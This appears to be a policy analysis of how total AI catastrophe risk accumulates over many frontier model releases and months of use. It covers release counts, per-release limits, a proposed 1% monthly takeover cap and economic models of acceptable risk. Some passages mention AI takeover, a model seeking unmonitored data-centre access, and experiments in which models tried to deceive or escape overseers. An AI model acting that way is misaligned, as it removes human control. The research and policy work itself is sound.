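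A drop in risk changes this, but only if it is large and comes soon. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Humanity then has a 64% chance of reaching the safer period, and its expected survival time, counting the cases where it doesn't get there, is about 640 centuries. Thorstad calculates that reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period instead lasts 50 centuries, the chance of getting through it is about 1 in 70,000, and the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century.

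Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect such a drop. People who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Cutting the risk from 20% to 0.1% per century is a two-hundredfold reduction, and Thorstad finds the appeal to growing wisdom too vague to support one.

One example is greater unity among nations. A country with 5% of the world's people might ignore most of the benefits of preventing a global catastrophe, while a united world would count them all. But this would make prevention at most twenty times as important to the decision-maker, which Thorstad considers far too little. That comparison is only rough, because caring twenty times as much about a risk need not reduce it by a factor of twenty. The reduction could be much smaller, or much larger if there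 are cheap precautions that no single country has wanted to pay for. Thorstad's point about patience is that voters may reject any government much more concerned about distant generations than they are.

Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument one of the best for a time of perils. Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, extra consumption is worth less and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. In his model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Under certain conditions, the best use of resources eventually makes the risk fall exponentially towards zero. This is the same pattern as in the series of releases whose risk falls by 5% each time, and it leaves a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

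Thorstad objects that most people who worry about existential risk blame technology, such as AI and engineered pathogens, rather than consumption. In the model, technology also helps produce safety, so results about limiting consumption may not apply to limiting technology. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to direct one towards it. And even if the best use of resources would reduce the risk, governments may not choose it, because each country would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

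A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* wrote that the model depends most on safety research reducing risk exponentially, and quickly enough to outpace the growth of the danger. The commenter had not checked this formally, but it fits the finite-sum condition, under which steady progress on safety is not enough if the remaining risks still add up without limit.

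These objections show that nobody has established that the risk will fall, but they don't show that it won't. They also leave out the important possibility that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote, saying that answering it would raise too many questions about AI for one paper. Anyone using this argument to justify a high risk from AI today would have to show that the later drop in risk is likely and that people have a good chance of surviving until then.

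## How many frontier models are released, and how fast is the number growing?

The example of 300 releases assumes 30 a year for ten years. Thirty a year is realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alone released at least 45 language and coding models in the twelve months to November 2026, although that total includes small versions and models launched on the same day. A stricter count gives about 15 a year for the whole industry. The assumption that companies will release the same number every year is harder to defend.

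### One year of releases

| Period | OpenAI (GPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 to Feb 2026 | 5.2, 5.2 Chat, 5.2 Pro (11 Dec); 5.2-Codex (18 Dec); 5.3-Codex (5 Feb) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb); Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb) | not counted |
| Mar to May 2026 | 5.3 Chat (3 Mar); 5.4, 5.4 Pro (5 Mar); 5.4 mini, 5.4 nano (17 Mar); 5.5, 5.5 Pro (23 Apr); Chat Latest (5 May) | Opus 4.7 (16 Apr); Opus 4.8 (28 May) | 3.5 Flash (19 May) |
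| Jun to Aug 2026 | 5.6 Sol, 5.6 Terra, 5.6 Luna (9 Jul); 5.6 Cyber (7 Aug) | Fable 5, Mythos 5 (9 Jun); Sonnet 5 (30 Jun); Opus 5 (24 Jul) | another Flash model; 3.7 Flash (mid-Aug) |
| Sep to Nov 2026 | 6 Astra (3 Sep); 6 Sol, 6 Luna (22 Sep); 6.1 Sol (29 Sep); 6.1 Terra (26 Oct); 6 Cyber (5 Nov); 6.2 Astra, 6.2 Sol (17 Nov) | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 (1 Sep); Sonnet 5.5 (Sep); Opus 5.5; Fable 5.2 | 3.8 Flash (2 Sep); 4 Argon (30 Sep); 4 Carbon; 4 Neon (18 Nov) |
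| Total | 25 | at least 13 | at least 7 |

The OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date, a volunteer-maintained record of software releases. It has 43 OpenAI entries for the year, but the table omits the 18 that are for images, speech or transcription. Anthropic's dates up to 1 September come from its *Release notes*. Google's entries start only in May, so its total is a minimum.

Companies release small models much more readily than large ones. Google shipped four models in its small, fast Flash line within 106 days, the last two three weeks apart, as Shao (2026) reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. Over the same months, its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its June launch date and was still unreleased in early September. Small models take less computing power to modify, so several research teams can test changes at once.

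More companies are also reaching the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot AI all launched frontier models within eight days in July. Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, found that six companies then had a model scoring above 50 on its index of general ability, up from two in early June.

### What counts as one release

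Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, counts training runs instead of product names in its forecasts. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Guidelines for the EU's AI Act instead count a modified model as new if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Outsiders often can't tell which models share a training run. Epoch AI tries not to count versions of a model separately in its list of the largest models, but it lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on an existing frontier model.

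Counting training runs can also hide differences in risk. At launch, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use, with safeguards that pass some queries to the weaker Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the same training run, they would count once, but the version with fewer safeguards could be much more dangerous.

Leaving smaller models out of the count is also risky, because some can perform about as well as larger ones. Shao reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of attempts on one coding test. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest-scoring of three models that OpenAI launched together in July, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index. Until June, only OpenAI and Anthropic had released a model that scored that high.

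Updates to existing models also add to the count. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe at least three changes to the style of existing models' answers between February and May 2026, including one in March to reduce teaser-style phrases. Minor updates like these may or may not add any risk of their own.

Some of the most capable models never appear in a list of releases. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and the company has no plans to release it. Outsiders can't count the many exploratory versions that Anthropic told Axios it routinely trains without intending to release them.

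### Forecasts based on training compute

The available forecasts count models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's compute from the hardware the company used and how long training lasted.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Its median projection was 10 models by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030. These are running totals, so they imply about 20 new models in 2026 and 50 in 2027.

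To make the projection, Epoch AI first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on hardware, the performance a dollar buys, and the length of training. It then projected how many notable models developers would publish that year. It gave each model a size by sampling from the pattern since 2010, in which a few models come close to the largest and most are far smaller. The forecast is the number of models whose sampled size is above the threshold.

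The median path continues past trends, with the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models growing by 18% a year. There would be 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 if investment stalled and only one or two developers kept up, and 528 if investment boomed across many developers. Epoch AI also tested a simplified version of the method by using data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average across four thresholds, which is fairly good for a two-year forecast but is little evidence of how accurate the forecasts for 2030 are.

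In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI forecast, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the world's total computing for AI, assumed that 40% of it would go to training models for release in 2026, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They expected between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

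The two forecasts for the 10²⁶-operation threshold are close at the end of 2026, with medians of 24 models from Kumar and Manning and about 30 from Epoch AI. By the end of 2027, the medians are 47 and 80. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of past models, so their agreement for 2026 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

Both totals rise steeply partly because the thresholds stay fixed while training runs grow. Kumar and Manning also counted models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, and this number barely changes. Their median is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the range for 2026 is 6 to 29.

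Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses another moving standard, counting a model as frontier if it ranks in the top ten by training compute when it is released. In April 2025 Epoch AI was still using the top five. More than ten models can qualify in a year under the top-ten rule, because a model that ranks in the top ten at release still counts after others overtake it.

Whether a fixed or a moving threshold is better depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous once ten larger models exist, so a fixed threshold makes more sense for that risk. A moving threshold suits dangers that come from abilities no earlier model had.

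### How the forecasts compare with 2026

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including three video generators, and another 22 that might be above that threshold. Developers had announced about two such models a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would have reached 45 by the end of 2025, which matches Kumar and Manning's median, and would reach 69 by the end of 2026. Their median for the end of 2026 is 77, with a range of 51 to 119.

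That comparison assumes a steady pace. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are hard to count directly for 2026 because companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI often has to infer it from test scores, and when checked against known models, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 32 new models above the threshold during 2026. As a rough comparison, the three companies in the table released 45 named models, but some of these share a training run or fall below the threshold, and other companies' models are missing. The forecast is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

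The largest models are a better test of Kumar and Manning's forecast. Their median forecast was two models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026, with a range of zero to five. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than the median forecast, or companies have stopped disclosing enough to identify them.

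### A low, a middle and a high count

Kumar and Manning's median estimate for 2026 is about 15 models, a low count that includes only new training runs close in size to the largest. Counting only models that were the strongest their company had yet put on general sale gives a similar figure, with roughly seven from OpenAI and six from Anthropic in the year to November.

Counting everything a company launches on one day as a single release gives a middle count of about 40. OpenAI had 16 such launches, Anthropic about 11 and Google at least seven. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z AI's GLM-5.2 add another five.

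A high count includes each named version and each update to an existing model. Adding those five and OpenAI's three style updates to the 45 models in the table gives 53, and a complete list would be longer.

At a 0.1% risk per release, ten years at 15, 40 or 53 releases a year would give a cumulative risk of 14%, 33% or 41%. But counting releases more finely doesn't increase the danger. If OpenAI's July launch of three models carried a 0.1% risk in total, each model's share would average about 0.03%. Multiplying the risk of a whole launch by the number of named versions would overstate the total.

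### How growth changes the total

Suppose that companies release 30 models in the first year and 30% more each year after that. They would release about 318 models in the tenth year and 30 × (1.3¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.3, or about 1,280, over the ten years. Without growth, the ten-year total would be 300. If each release carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, this growth raises the cumulative ten-year risk from 26% to 72%.

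| Growth per year | Releases in year 10 | Ten-year total | Cumulative risk at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 300 | 26% |
| 11% | 77 | 502 | 39% |
| 18% | 133 | 706 | 51% |
| 30% | 318 | 1,279 | 72% |

Each of these rates has some support. Kumar and Manning's moving threshold gives almost no growth. Epoch AI found that the number of models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute has grown by about 11% a year since 2010, and the number of notable models by 18%. For models above 10²⁵ operations, Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028, or growth of 30% a year. This growth slows from about 45% in the first year to 20% in the last, so the forecast doesn't support 30% a year for a whole decade.

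The website endoflife.date lists four language and coding models that OpenAI released in the year to November 2024, 25 in the next year and 25 in the year after that. OpenAI released at least one of these models on 4 days in the first year, 13 in the second and 16 in the third. These figures leave out previews, but they suggest a jump followed by much slower growth.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the United States released 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30, and that the number fell in every major region. The report takes its data from Epoch AI, which keeps adding older models, so part of the fall may disappear. Epoch AI attributes an earlier decline in its data mostly to delays in adding models.

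Growth could also speed up again. Google says AI agents that repeatedly test and refine its models sped up the development of Gemini 3.8 Flash. If such agents do the same for larger models, past trends will be a poor guide to the number of releases, and ten-year totals well above 300 will become more likely.

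## What limit per release does a ceiling on total risk imply?

A regulator can work backwards from a ceiling on total risk to a limit for each release. Suppose companies will release 300 equally risky models over ten years, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time must not exceed 1%. The chance that all 300 releases avoid a catastrophe must then be at least 99%, so each release's chance of avoiding one must be at least the 300th root of 0.99, or about 0.9999665. The risk per release can therefore be at most about 0.00335%, or 1 in 29,900.

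For a ceiling C and n releases, the per-release limit is

p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n).

This is the earlier conversion from a decade's risk to a yearly one, with releases in place of years. When C is small, the limit per release is close to C/n. Dividing 1% by 300 gives 1 in 30,000, which is almost exactly right, while dividing 10% by 300 gives a limit about 5% stricter than necessary.

Division always errs on the strict side, and it keeps the total under the ceiling even if assessors overlook links between models.

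The table gives the limit per release for three possible numbers of releases in a decade. There would be 150 releases at the low count of about 15 a year, and 1,280 if releases started at 30 a year and grew by 30% annually.

| Ceiling on the total | 150 releases | 300 releases | 1,280 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,420 | 1 in 2,850 | 1 in 12,100 |
| 1% | 1 in 14,900 | 1 in 29,900 | 1 in 127,000 |
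| 0.1% | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 1.28 million |

A risk of 0.1% per release is nearly three times the limit for a 10% ceiling on total risk over 300 releases, and about 30 times the limit for a 1% ceiling.

### When the number of releases grows

Suppose a regulator wants a 1% ceiling on total risk over a decade, expects 300 releases, and limits the risk from each release to 1 in 29,900. If companies release 1,280 models instead, the total risk could reach 4.2% without anyone breaking the rule. If the regulator had set the limit for a 10% ceiling, again expecting 300 releases, the total could reach 36%.

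The regulator could instead fix the risk for each year and divide it among that year's releases. A 1% ceiling over ten years allows about 0.1% a year. With 30 releases in the first year, each could again have a risk of up to 1 in 29,900. With 318 releases in the tenth year, each would have to stay below about 1 in 316,000. Companies would need to make each model more than ten times safer than in the first year to keep the yearly total the same.

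A yearly total also prevents a company from tripling its allowance by launching one model under three names, as it could under a fixed limit per release. The three versions would have to split the company's share of the total. But someone then has to decide how large each company's share is, and a newcomer's share has to come from the others.

A regulator who doesn't know how many years of releases lie ahead could still keep total risk within a 1% ceiling by allowing half of that risk in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on, because these shares never add up to more than the whole. But the limit would soon become extremely strict. The risk allowed in the tenth year would be about 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33 million per release if there were 318 releases that year.

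The limit also doesn't have to be the same for every release. If the regulator allowed one model with a 0.5% risk, that model would use up half of a 1% ceiling, and the other 299 would each have to stay below about 1 in 59,000. This might be sensible if the one model were exceptionally useful, but an exception for one company would make the limit stricter for everyone else.

### A cap of 1% per company per month

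The most detailed published proposal to limit accumulated risk comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop. *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options for slowing American AI development. The government could pause improvements to the most capable models, set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, or stop companies from using their newest models to do AI research. The fourth option is to limit the existential risk from each company's ongoing operation, for example to less than 1% a month.

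Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The group considers this the best regime in principle, because companies would have to slow down only when doing so made them safer. Companies could also comply by switching to a less efficient but safer kind of AI. But the group warns that this regime would take longer to prepare than the other options and would be easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse.

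The 1% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which imagines that AI would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75%, and supposes that regulation could lower this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It says this means an average of roughly 1% per month for three companies.

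This calculation is a reconstruction, because the group doesn't show its own. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. A 40% ceiling leaves a 60% chance of survival, so the limit per company-month is 1 − 0.6^(1/54), or 0.94%, which is consistent with the group's "roughly 1%". By the same method, the 75% risk at full speed works out to 2.5% per company-month, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by more than 60%.

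The period would last 18 months at full speed, but the proposal is meant to slow it down. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which models a similar cap, allows up to 30 months. Over 30 months, three companies would operate for a total of 90 company-months. At a 1% risk per company-month, the total risk would be about 60%, compared with 40% in the example. To stay at 40%, each company would have to keep its monthly risk to 0.57%.

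The group may have had a longer period in mind, since 0.94% and 0.57% both round to 1%. A regulator would still have to choose between them, because over 30 months they produce total risks of 57% and 40%. A longer period lowers the total only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the period grows.

The number of companies matters in the same way. If six companies each ran a 0.94% monthly risk for 18 months, the chance of survival would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the chance of a takeover 64%. Six is plausible, given how many companies had reached the frontier by July 2026. A separate cap for each company would have to tighten as more companies joined.

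The 1% is also an average. The group expects less risk early in the period than later, so it would set the maximum for any single month above 1%. Suppose companies ran a 0.5% risk in each of the first nine months. They could then run about 1.4% in each of the last nine and keep the total at 40%. But if the law only capped each month at 1.4%, companies could run that much risk from the start and bring the total to about 53%. Keeping the total to 40% would take either a second limit, on risk over the whole period, or a monthly cap that starts low.

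### Why the proposed cap is so high

The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold "enormously high" in one sense. It compares the cap with American aviation rules, which allow at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. An aircraft at that limit would fly for about 114,000 years, on average, before such a failure. A company at the 1% limit would cause an irreversible AI takeover after 100 months on average, or a little over eight years. The group also notes that a takeover, in which humanity would permanently lose power and might die out, is much worse than a plane crash.

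It gives two reasons for accepting the figure anyway. The first is that even 1% may be extremely hard to reach when AI is improving so quickly. Companies might need plans for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than they expected, or if they catch a model trying to get unmonitored access to their data centre. They would also need internal rules strong enough to convince an outside assessor that staff would follow those plans.

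The other reason is China. The group suggests setting the target at the level of risk the United States could achieve alone, assuming other countries don't regulate adequately. The government could tighten the target if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. The 40% is therefore a rough guess at what one country could manage in a race, and is little guide to how much risk people ought to accept. Someone who thinks a 40% chance of takeover is intolerable could accept every number in the example and still conclude that the United States should seek an international agreement first. The group recommends moving to international limits as early as possible, and thinks they could provide years or even decades of extra time.

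The group also admits it's hard to define when a takeover becomes irreversible. An early sign, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, is somewhat vague and may be hard to agree on. A late sign, such as a billion deaths, might come well after governments had lost the power to intervene. The choice affects how strict the cap is, because an early sign is more likely to occur than a late one.

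### One tolerance, many developers

Other proposals leave the number open or use one only to illustrate a method. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers start from a risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed, preferably stated as a probability and a severity per unit of time. In the paper's "illustrative fictional example", a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skills needs a certain level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

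A developer that runs a 1% risk every year has a 9.6% chance of causing such damage within ten years. With ten such developers, the chance that at least one causes it in that time is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, if their risks are independent.

A 1% annual risk per developer may be acceptable for a loss of $500 million. Ten developers would then cause one such loss per decade on average, at an expected cost of $50 million a year, or about a ten-thousandth of the estimated global cost of cybercrime. If each developer instead ran a 1% annual risk of human extinction, the chance of extinction within ten years would be 63%. A company therefore can't take a percentage that seems prudent in its policy for one harm and apply it to a worse harm without recalculating the total risk.

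Developers also have to share a tolerance that is set for society as a whole. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and argue that regulators should set it through a democratic process. Until that happens, Campos and colleagues want each developer to set and publish its own. But if society would accept 1% a year in total and ten developers each adopt 1%, the total risk is about ten times what society would accept, and an equal share for each developer would have been about 0.1%.

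The framework describes the tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among different capabilities. A company that wanted to improve its model's coding, for example, might allot more of its budget to cyberattacks and less to other dangers. The framework is written for a single developer, but the idea would work equally well for dividing a national or global total among companies.

In practice, companies are far from doing this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published policies, scored every one of them below 25% on defining risk tolerances. Many of the policies' thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so nobody can calculate a limit per release from them.

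### Ceilings for losing control of AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a far stricter number. In a comment for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, which graded AI companies on safety, he asked for proof that the companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He said they admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, but he didn't say what period those figures cover.

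If Russell's ceiling covers the whole industry and companies release 30 models a year, the limit for each release is about 1 in 3 billion. If the ceiling applies to each company separately, the limit is looser. OpenAI had about 16 launches in the year to November 2026, so its limit would be about 1 in 1.6 billion per launch.

Russell describes the figure as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors, but others who make that comparison give different numbers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives the American standard as less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of damage to a reactor's core. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) gives less than 1 in a million a year for a meltdown. Russell's figure is 10,000 times stricter than the first and 100 times stricter than the second.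 Some of the gap could come from counting different events, since a damaged core doesn't always release radiation. "As safe as a nuclear reactor" could therefore mean a limit per release of 1 in 300,000 or 1 in 3 billion.

Engels and Baek's paper with the physicist Max Tegmark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposes estimating the "Compton constant", the probability that powerful AI escapes human control, but sets no ceiling on it. The constant is named after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story the paper calls apocryphal, he and his colleagues calculated before the first nuclear test in 1945 that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000, and he supported the test on that basis.

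A ceiling of 3 in 100,000 for all 300 releases would allow each a risk of 1 in 10 million. If each release were instead treated like a new nuclear test and allowed a risk of 3 in 100,000, the total would be 0.9%. The historical figure is also uncertain. The news site dev.ua, citing The Guardian, gives it as slightly less than 1 in 3 million, about 90 times lower, which would limit each of the 300 releases to about 1 in 900 million.

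Engels and colleagues consider what happens if people have to keep control of a new AI at regular intervals, with the same chance of failure each time. The chance that people still have control shrinks exponentially. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this with a "control half-life", the time until that chance falls to one half. They attribute an estimate of 10% to 20% for losing control to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. With that risk at each attempt, the half-life would be only three to seven attempts. With a risk of 3 in 100,000, it would be about 23,000 attempts, or some 770 years at 30 releases a year. They point out that the interval between attempts also matters, and that good policy might lengthen it.

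Their experiments give some idea of how far present methods are from any of these numbers. They had language models play games in which one model tried to deceive or escape and another tried to stop it. From the results, they estimated that a chain of AI overseers would succeed against a considerably more capable opponent 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape from an AI company and 51.7% of the time in a debate, where a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. The games were simplified and the researchers had told the models to misbehave, so the failure rates aren't estimates of real risk. But a method that fails about half the time in a game can't by itself support a limit of one in millions.

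The table converts these ceilings into limits per release, assuming 30 releases a year. It treats a ceiling with no stated period as a ten-year total.

| Source of the figure | Event | Ceiling | Limit per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's example | Irreversible AI takeover | 40% in 18 months | 1 in 89 |
| Scott Aaronson | Human extinction | 2% in total | 1 in 14,850 |
| Reactor standard in Engels and colleagues | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 300,000 |
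| Compton, in Engels and colleagues | Igniting the atmosphere | 3 in 100,000 in total | 1 in 10 million |
| Reactor standard in the Future of Life Institute's proposal | Meltdown | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 30 million |
| Stuart Russell | Loss of control over AI | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 3 billion |

The loosest limit is more than 30 million times the strictest. Estimates of the number of releases differ by perhaps a factor of ten, so the limit depends far more on the choice of ceiling than on the number of releases.

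The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs, proposes requirements that depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent an AI system is, but it doesn't choose a number. For a system strong in two of these, a company would have to show that the risk of major harm is "below authorized levels", which national authorities would set. For a system strong in all three, the company would have to prove mathematically that people can control it. A sound proof would amount to a limit of zero for the dangers it covers. Those dangers would add nothing to the total risk, however many systems were released, and the remaining risk would come from whatever the proof left out.

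### Benefits, and the risk of not building AI

A ceiling of one in a hundred million does not account for the benefits of AI. If advanced AI could end poverty or cure most diseases, a rule that blocked it over a tiny risk might do more harm than good. This objection is serious because most safety rules allow some danger in return for a benefit.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses standard economics to work out how much risk from AI is worth accepting. In the paper's simple model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction, and people have to decide how many years to use it. Jones chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and calls the risk figures "completely made up".

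How long people should keep using AI depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's spending. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 for an average American who consumes $40,000 a year, a ratio of about 6. If another year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of losing everything, it is worthwhile as long as the ratio is below 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra spending matters less to them and life becomes more valuable, and they should stop using AI when it reaches 10.

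How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. With "log utility", each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The ratio then rises so slowly that it reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, at a total extinction risk of 33%. Economists also use functions in which wellbeing has an upper limit. With one common version, people should stop after 4.5 years, at a risk of 4%. If they are even more averse to risk, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

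If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio has to stay below 5. It is already 6, so people should not use the AI at all. At a ratio of 6, the most risk they should accept is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.67% a year. With 30 releases a year, that is a limit of about 1 in 1,800 per release, which tightens to 1 in 3,000 when the ratio reaches 10. So even an economic analysis with generous estimates of the benefits implies a limit per release, though a far looser one than Russell's.

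The limit depends on how much a person consumes. In the 4.5-year version of the model, someone with half the average American's consumption has a ratio of 2.5 and would accept a risk of up to 4% a year, or 1 in 750 per release. Someone with twice the average has a ratio of 13 and would accept 1 in 3,900 per release. Jones observes that people in poor countries may be more willing than people in rich ones to accept risk for higher living standards. Extinction would affect all of them, so a single ceiling can't match the limit each person would choose.

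The result changes most if AI helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does, and they are measured in the same units as the lives at risk. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers a single one-time risk of extinction in exchange for 10% growth. If wellbeing has an upper limit, people should accept a risk of 2% or less. If AI also halved the death rate, they should accept about 25%, even under that more cautious assumption about wellbeing. Spread over 300 releases, this raises the limit per release from 1 in 14,850 to about 1 in 1,040.

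AI might also protect humanity from other dangers, so refusing to build it has risks too. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* argues strongly against gambling with extinction, but it makes an exception for AI that reduces other extinction risks. It compares developing AI without that benefit to playing a hundred rounds of Russian roulette for a million dollars a round, where the player would almost certainly die even if the prize were a billion dollars.

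The comparison is right about the repetition but overstates the risk each time. A player with a six-chamber revolver has about a 1 in 80 million chance of surviving a hundred turns, while a hundred releases at a risk of 1 in 29,900 each carry a total risk of 0.3%. The essay's argument is good against repeating a substantial risk indefinitely, but much weaker against a limited number of releases under a strict ceiling.

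A stronger reply is that people may be able to get the benefits without the risk. The Future of Life Institute argues that almost all the benefits could come from AI built for specific problems, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. This is plausible for some kinds of medicine and science, but less so for the tenfold and larger gains in living standards in Jones's model, which come from AI that can take over innovation in general.

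The other alternative is to build the same AI later. Jones's simple model compares using AI with not using it, and leaves out waiting until it is safer. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and AI would remove them all. Over a century they would add up to 9.5%, so an AI with a one-time 5% risk looks better than no AI. But a year's delay would add only about 0.1% to the risk, so waiting would be safer if a year of safety research lowered the AI's own risk from 5% to 4.8%. People whom AI could have saved would also die during the delay, which is why AI's effect on death rates matters so much. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause to Jones's model, and in its corrected code pausing is the better choice for some input values.

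Jones (2025) makes a similar case for spending money on safety in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average income. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of national income every year to reduce the risk from AI is justified, even if one gives no weight to future generations. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

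The same valuation applies to a single release. Removing a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction is worth about $3,300 per person, or more than $1 trillion for the United States. At 1 in 29,900, the limit for a 1% ceiling over 300 releases, removing the remaining risk would still be worth over $110 billion. A company that could remove that risk by delaying a model for a few months would seldom lose that much, but it would bear the cost of the delay while nearly all the benefit went to other people.

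## Does the risk come with each new model or with each month of use?

If companies stopped releasing models, people would go on using the ones already released, and one of those could still cause a catastrophe years later. Counting by release leaves out this continuing risk, because it adds risk for each new model and for nothing else.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which grows with the time spent in some condition, from step risk, which comes with a transition, however long it takes. An EA Forum entry on the distinction gives asteroids as an example of state risk. The chance that one hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029 because of the extra year.

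The risk comes both with each new model and with each month of use. Training a more capable model carries a one-time risk because nobody has yet seen what it can do or how it behaves. The risk then continues for as long as the model is in use, since every month is another chance for criminals to misuse it or for the model to act against its developer's intentions.

### A total that includes both

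Suppose that companies release 300 models over ten years, each with a step risk of 0.01%, and that having models in use carries a state risk of 0.02% a month. The releases add 0.030 to the cumulative hazard, and the 120 months add 0.024. The total of 0.054 converts to a 5.3% chance of catastrophe. Halving the number of releases lowers the chance only to 3.8%, because the months still add 0.024.

| Scenario | Hazard from releases | Hazard from months of use | Total risk |
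|---|---|---|---|
| 300 releases in 10 years | 0.030 | 0.024 | 5.3% |
| 150 releases in 10 years | 0.015 | 0.024 | 3.8% |
| 300 releases in 10 years, half the monthly risk | 0.030 | 0.012 | 4.1% |
| 300 releases in 20 years | 0.030 | 0.048 | 7.5% |

An assessor who spreads the monthly risk over the models can keep counting by release, but the sum is correct only for the number of releases used in the calculation. With 300 releases, this adds 0.008% to each, for a total of 0.018% per release. Applying that figure to 150 releases gives 2.7% instead of 3.8%.

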